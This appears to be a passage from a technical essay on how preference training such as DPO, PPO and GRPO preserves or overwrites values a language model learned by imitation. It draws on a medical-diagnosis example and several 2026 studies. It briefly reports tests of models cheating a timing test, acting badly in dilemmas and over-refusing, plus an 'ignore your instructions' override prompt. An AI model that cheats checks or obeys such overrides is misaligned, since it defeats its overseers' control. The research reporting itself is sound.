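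The researchers tested this on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human annotators. Sets of only two to four preference models came closer to the recorded shares than any single reward function could if it always chose the same side of each pair. The gains levelled off at about six models. The researchers also prove that the number of models needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of people.

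The comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because a Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities rather than a single winner. For the diagnosis question, the best single ranking has an average squared error of about 0.18 against the recorded shares, compared with only 0.0025 for the fitted model at the start of this section. But a policy trained hard to maximise the Bradley–Terry scores would nearly always recommend Ask, however well those scores predicted the votes. A calibrated set of reward functions can produce several policies, one for each function, and the developer can let users choose between them or draw one at random.

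Matching every pair does not guarantee that these policies reflect what people want. Consider a different group of 100 people.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Ask | Withhold | Tell |
| 35 | Tell | Withhold | Ask |
| 10 | Tell | Ask | Withhold |

They divide 55 to 45 for Ask over Tell, 65 to 35 for Ask over Withhold, and 55 to 45 for Withhold over Tell, as the original demonstrators do. A set of reward functions based on this table would therefore be perfectly calibrated for the original group too. But a policy drawn from that set would never recommend Withhold, the first choice of 35 of the original demonstrators. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot detect such differences from pairs alone and would need to collect rankings or favourites from larger sets of answers.

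They also worry that a set might include an extreme view, and prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary without losing much calibration. They define an outlier as a reward function with at least twice the lowest possible rate of disagreement. On the diagnosis question, even the best single ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 42% of pairs, so an outlier would have to disagree on 84%. The opposite ranking disagrees on only 58%, so no view counts as an outlier. The definition can catch a fringe opinion when most people agree, but it is little help when they are deeply divided. On highly contested issues, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the population.

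### Whether one score is enough

A policy has to act, so every alternative to a single score eventually needs a rule for turning several scores into one action, such as using a cautious score, drawing at random or letting the user choose. A single score settles that choice in advance for every answer. It can also identify a compromise that imitation would miss. Most people prefer Ask to either of the other answers and nobody ranks it last, so a developer who had to choose one answer for everyone could reasonably choose it.

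The argument against a single score is that it doesn't show whose preferences lost. Ask's lead of 0.405 means it has a 60% chance of winning a comparison. The same lead could come from 100 people who are each unsure and choose Ask 60% of the time, or from 60 people who always prefer Ask and 40 who never do. Nobody has much reason to object to the result in the first case, but in the second the same 40 people lose every time, and the developer can't tell this from the score. The developer ought to know if those people are mostly patients or mostly relatives.

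This seems a good reason to keep better records, but not to avoid single scores altogether. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest first learning, for each pair of answers, what share of people prefer one to the other, and then applying a voting rule to those shares. The developer could use the Borda count, or score each answer by the number of rivals it beats by a majority minus the number that beat it. The second rule gives Ask 2, Withhold 0 and Tell −2, so whether Withhold and Tell tie depends on the rule the developer chooses. Some rules need more information than the shares. Counting first choices, for example, would give Withhold 35 votes in the original group and none in the alternative one, although both groups split the same way on every pair.

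Learning the shares makes the rule visible, so other people can question it. The developer also has to record who made each comparison, or at least which group they belonged to, to identify the losing side. Those records could show whether the 45 people who rank Ask above Withhold but below Tell are content with Ask or regard any delay in telling a patient as a betrayal, since the fitted scores are the same either way.

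## How much of the imitated values survives preference training

The imitated policy recommends Tell 45% of the time, Withhold 35% and Ask 20%. The preference model scores Ask 0.405 above the other two answers. How far preference training should move the policy towards Ask depends on β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the imitated policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

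Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The policy that maximises it multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β):

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the first formula turns the quantity to maximise into

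β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, and the KL divergence is never negative. The developer therefore does best by setting π equal to π\*, which makes the divergence zero.

In the diagnosis example, we can set the scores of Tell and Withhold to 0, which makes Ask's score 0.405. Since exp(0.405) is 1.5, the formula multiplies Ask's share by 1.5 when β is 1, by 1.5² when β is 0.5 and by 1.5¹⁰ when β is 0.1. It then rescales all three shares to sum to 1.

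| | Ask multiplied by | Tell | Withhold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 1 | 1.5 | 40.9% | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.25 | 36.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 57.7 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 93.5% |

The outcome thus depends on both the imitation target and the preference model. With the same scores, Tell can be the most common answer, tie with Ask or almost disappear. The starting mixture matters too. If only 2 of the 100 demonstrators had written Ask, the policy would recommend it 54% of the time at β = 0.1, instead of 94%. If nobody had written Ask and the policy gave it zero probability, no score could raise that probability above zero.

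Tell also stays ahead of Withhold at a ratio of 45 to 35 at every β, because the preference model scores them equally. Their order therefore comes entirely from imitation, even though most of the demonstrators prefer Withhold to Tell.

DPO has the same optimum when it learns from the same comparisons, unless one answer wins every comparison with another. In that case, training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, as it does with Bradley–Terry scores. The final policy then depends on when training stops, and β no longer determines it.

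The choice of reference model can make a large difference. *Select Before Use* (2026) reports that picking one better suited to the preference data raised one measure of answer quality by up to 67.6% over the baselines.

### What ordinary preference data changed

In experiments, imitated values often survive preference training, though one might expect from the formula that they rarely would. Researchers often set β to 0.1 or lower, and at 0.05 even Ask's modest lead would give it more than 99% of the probability.

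Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values of four pretrained models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, through SFT and preference training. Each model answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

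For SFT, the researchers used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by another OpenAI model. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The models quickly learned these tendencies. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the same model's supportive share by 15 points and left its neutral share almost unchanged.

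In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals or near-refusals rather than balanced answers. Much of what the models imitated was therefore GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take a position.

The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning, used here with a separate preference model and a KL penalty. SimPO learns directly from the pairs, as DPO does, but has no reference policy. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer, with a minimum gap as the target.

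Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for most of them but not all. For the smaller Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the changes on abortion, immigration and climate action were typically about 10 points or less. The largest change was on climate action, where SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20.

### What happened when the answers took opposite sides

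In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance. To test whether this explained the small changes, the researchers collected 9,453 prompts and had another model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They did one set of training runs with the supporting answer always marked as preferred and another with the opposing answer always marked as preferred.

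The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose, in percentage points, averaged over the 11 topics.

| SFT data and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3B, support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| WildChat, Llama 3B, oppose | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B, support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B, oppose | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Alpaca, support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
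| Alpaca, oppose | 36 | 27 | 2 |

DPO could overturn what SFT had taught. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO moved the policy only partway toward the preferred stance when that stance was rare after SFT, but their appendix reports much larger changes. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, to the death penalty by 81, and to immigration by 46. The main text mistakenly gives the immigration figure as a rise in support.

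They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT. This holds for the WildChat-trained models in the table, but after training on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 36 points on average and by 54 on economic and social policy. The appendix gives identical changes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the last two rows probably describe only one of them.

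Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times higher than PPO's and SimPO's. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from the higher learning rate rather than from the method itself.

Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point in PPO, as the formula predicts. For DPO, they write that a smaller β keeps it closer, and they cite an experiment in support. This reverses the standard result, in which a smaller β makes the same preferences move the policy further. A short training run might explain the discrepancy, because a smaller β also shrinks DPO's first gradients, although common optimisers cancel much of that effect. A small β is therefore not a reliable way to preserve imitated values with DPO.

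### The penalty or the comparisons

The imitated values survived ordinary preference training, perhaps either because the penalty limited how much the policy could change or because the comparisons provided little training signal to change it.

Suppose people only compare answers that make the same recommendation, such as a clear Tell answer and a rambling Tell answer. The preference model learns to reward clarity, but the comparisons give no evidence that any recommendation is better than another. If the model scores the recommendations equally, the formula gives a policy that is clearer but still recommends Tell, Withhold and Ask in the proportions 45, 35 and 20, whatever β is. A developer who suspects that the penalty is preserving these proportions should try a smaller β, while one who suspects the comparisons needs pairs whose answers make different recommendations.

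The results for DPO favour the second explanation. With the same starting model, method and β of 0.1, support on abortion rose by 7 points with UltraFeedback and by 84 points with the opposed answers. The penalty can't account for that difference, because only the data changed.

Ordinary human preferences can have a similar effect if developers select the right pairs. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one answer followed a particular value more closely than the other. They found 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and used DPO to train a separate model on each set. Training consistently moved the models towards their target values.

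That test was easier in one respect, because the researchers had first removed value-related examples from the SFT data, so DPO did not have to reverse a view learned during SFT. They also had to drop 17 of their original 66 values because the public datasets contained too few suitable pairs. Ordinary preference data can change a model's values, but many of its pairs are unrelated to values.

The penalty still matters, since Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO moved the policy more when they reduced β. But SimPO, which has no penalty, changed values less than DPO did, so a policy can stay near its starting point even when nothing in the objective keeps it there.

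### Reversing one side's answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested a case closer to the diagnosis example, with real groups who disagree. They took US survey questions whose most common answer differed between Democrats and Republicans, and trained models on 11 mixtures of the two parties' answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic. They then trained each model again on a new mixture and measured which party's answers it chose more often.

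The second round used SFT, DPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt (here eight), and training reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. For each prompt, the researchers drew one party's answer at random, in the proportions of the new mixture, and rewarded the policy's answers that matched it.

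The table shows what it took to undo the most extreme starting points in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. "Balanced" means that 40% to 60% of the answers that matched either party were Democratic.

| Second round | First trained only on Republican answers | First trained only on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Balanced when half the new data was Democratic | Balanced when half the new data was Republican |
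| DPO | Balanced at 70% Democratic | Changed sides between 60% and 70% Republican |
| GRPO | Still Republican at 100% Democratic | Balanced at 80% to 100% Republican, but never changed sides |

A second round of SFT replaced the old mixture with the new one, as expected with maximum likelihood training. The loss contains no reference policy, so the earlier training affects only the second round's starting weights. The learning rate was also 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO, which must have made the first round easier to overwrite.

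DPO left the models close to where they started when the new data was balanced. The formula predicts this. If a share q of the comparisons favours the Democratic answer, the best DPO policy multiplies the odds of that answer by

(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

An even split leaves the policy's odds unchanged, however one-sided they already are. With the β of 0.1 used here, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by about 58 and a 70% majority by about 4,800. A policy that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an answer would need roughly a two-thirds majority to become balanced, which is close to what the researchers found.

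Balanced comparisons therefore don't correct a one-sided policy the way balanced demonstrations do. If developers trained a policy on Tell answers alone and later decided that this was unfair to the other side, new SFT data with equal numbers of Tell and Withhold answers would produce an even mixture. But DPO on comparisons that Tell and Withhold win equally often would leave the policy recommending Tell.

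The GRPO results need a different explanation, because the researchers had set its KL penalty to zero. GRPO learns from differences between the policy's own answers. If all eight answers recommend the same thing and earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. If the policy gives the other side's answer a probability of 0.1%, the chance of that answer appearing in eight attempts is less than 1%. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) describes this more generally as a rich-get-richer process, in which the solution a model learns depends on the strategies it tries at the start.

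The same thing may have happened with PPO in Bhatia and colleagues' study, since PPO also learns from answers the policy writes. After training on WildChat, the models were mostly neutral, so they would seldom have produced the strongly opposed answers the preference model rewarded. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability mainly to the penalty, but both causes could have contributed.

Combining the methods made an early preference even harder to remove. When DPO came between SFT and GRPO, 4 of the 11 starting points for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo 2 never reached an even balance at any final mixture. DPO had made the models more confident in their answers, which probably reduced the variety available to GRPO even further.

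### What remains after a reversal

Earlier training can still affect a model after later training has reversed its answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues took models that had gone through two rounds of training and halved the change that the second round had made to their parameters. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers stopped giving the Democratic answer on 59% of the questions where they had given it, compared with only 13% for models that had started out balanced and then become Democratic.

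A prompt telling the models to ignore their instructions and choose the other party's answer hardly ever worked on those that had switched, but it worked on 39% of questions for those that had started out balanced. A developer who tests only with prompts could therefore conclude that a reversal is secure, even though further changes to the parameters would easily undo it.

A model's preferences can also pass to other models that imitate it. The researchers had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, on mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and used SFT to train smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion on a contested issue, but in every combination the researchers tried, the smaller model leaned towards the preference of the model whose answers it was trained on. If one of the original models supplied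 the demonstrations for a new chatbot, removing every answer about a contested topic might not stop the chatbot from picking up that model's preference.

### Evidence from production models

These experiments used small models and fairly short training runs. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from a team at Google DeepMind, reports a similar result for two much larger systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions, using Gemini's own SFT data, and compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages of training.

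The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" across the tests. Some tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. Others presented dilemmas in which a model could act badly, or a programming task on which it could cheat a timing test. The team also ran both models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and used automated graders to look for unwanted behaviour.

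The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim that it holds for other families of models or for future versions of Gemini. They also warn that many of the problems flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. Readers of the post pointed out that the comparison does not show how much of the behaviour was already present after pretraining, and that Gemini's later safety training may have been weak. Later training might change the behaviour much more in another pipeline than it did in Gemini's.

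The finding is also relevant to safety, where people usually agree more about what a model should do than they do on the diagnosis question. If the later stages contained few comparisons between answers with different values, we would expect the imitated values to survive for the same reason that they survived training on UltraFeedback. The same team had difficulty removing traits by filtering the SFT data, which suggests that keeping an unwanted value out at that stage isn't easy either.

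Other results from 2026 point the other way. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined copies of open models saved after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, DPO increased the model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion from 19 to 42 points on the paper's measure. After such a change, a policy might keep its 45/35/20 mixture when a user asks a neutral question, yet recommend Withhold to almost anyone who says they would rather keep the diagnosis secret.

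OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that later training largely erased the influence of earlier training on documents about AI systems. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained copies of it on 230,000 such documents. The AI systems behaved well in one copy's documents and badly in another's. Every copy then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

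On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected direction. In realistic conversations and tasks, the differences mostly disappeared, and on one test the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. The researchers write that any effect of the documents there was "trumped by the effect of more RL".

This is weaker evidence about imitated values than it appears, because the documents described how AI systems behave rather than demonstrating how to answer a user. The later training also began with SFT, which can overwrite an earlier preference on its own, as it did in the experiment with Democratic and Republican answers. To find out which stage erased the difference, the researchers would have to test the copies after SFT and again after reinforcement learning.
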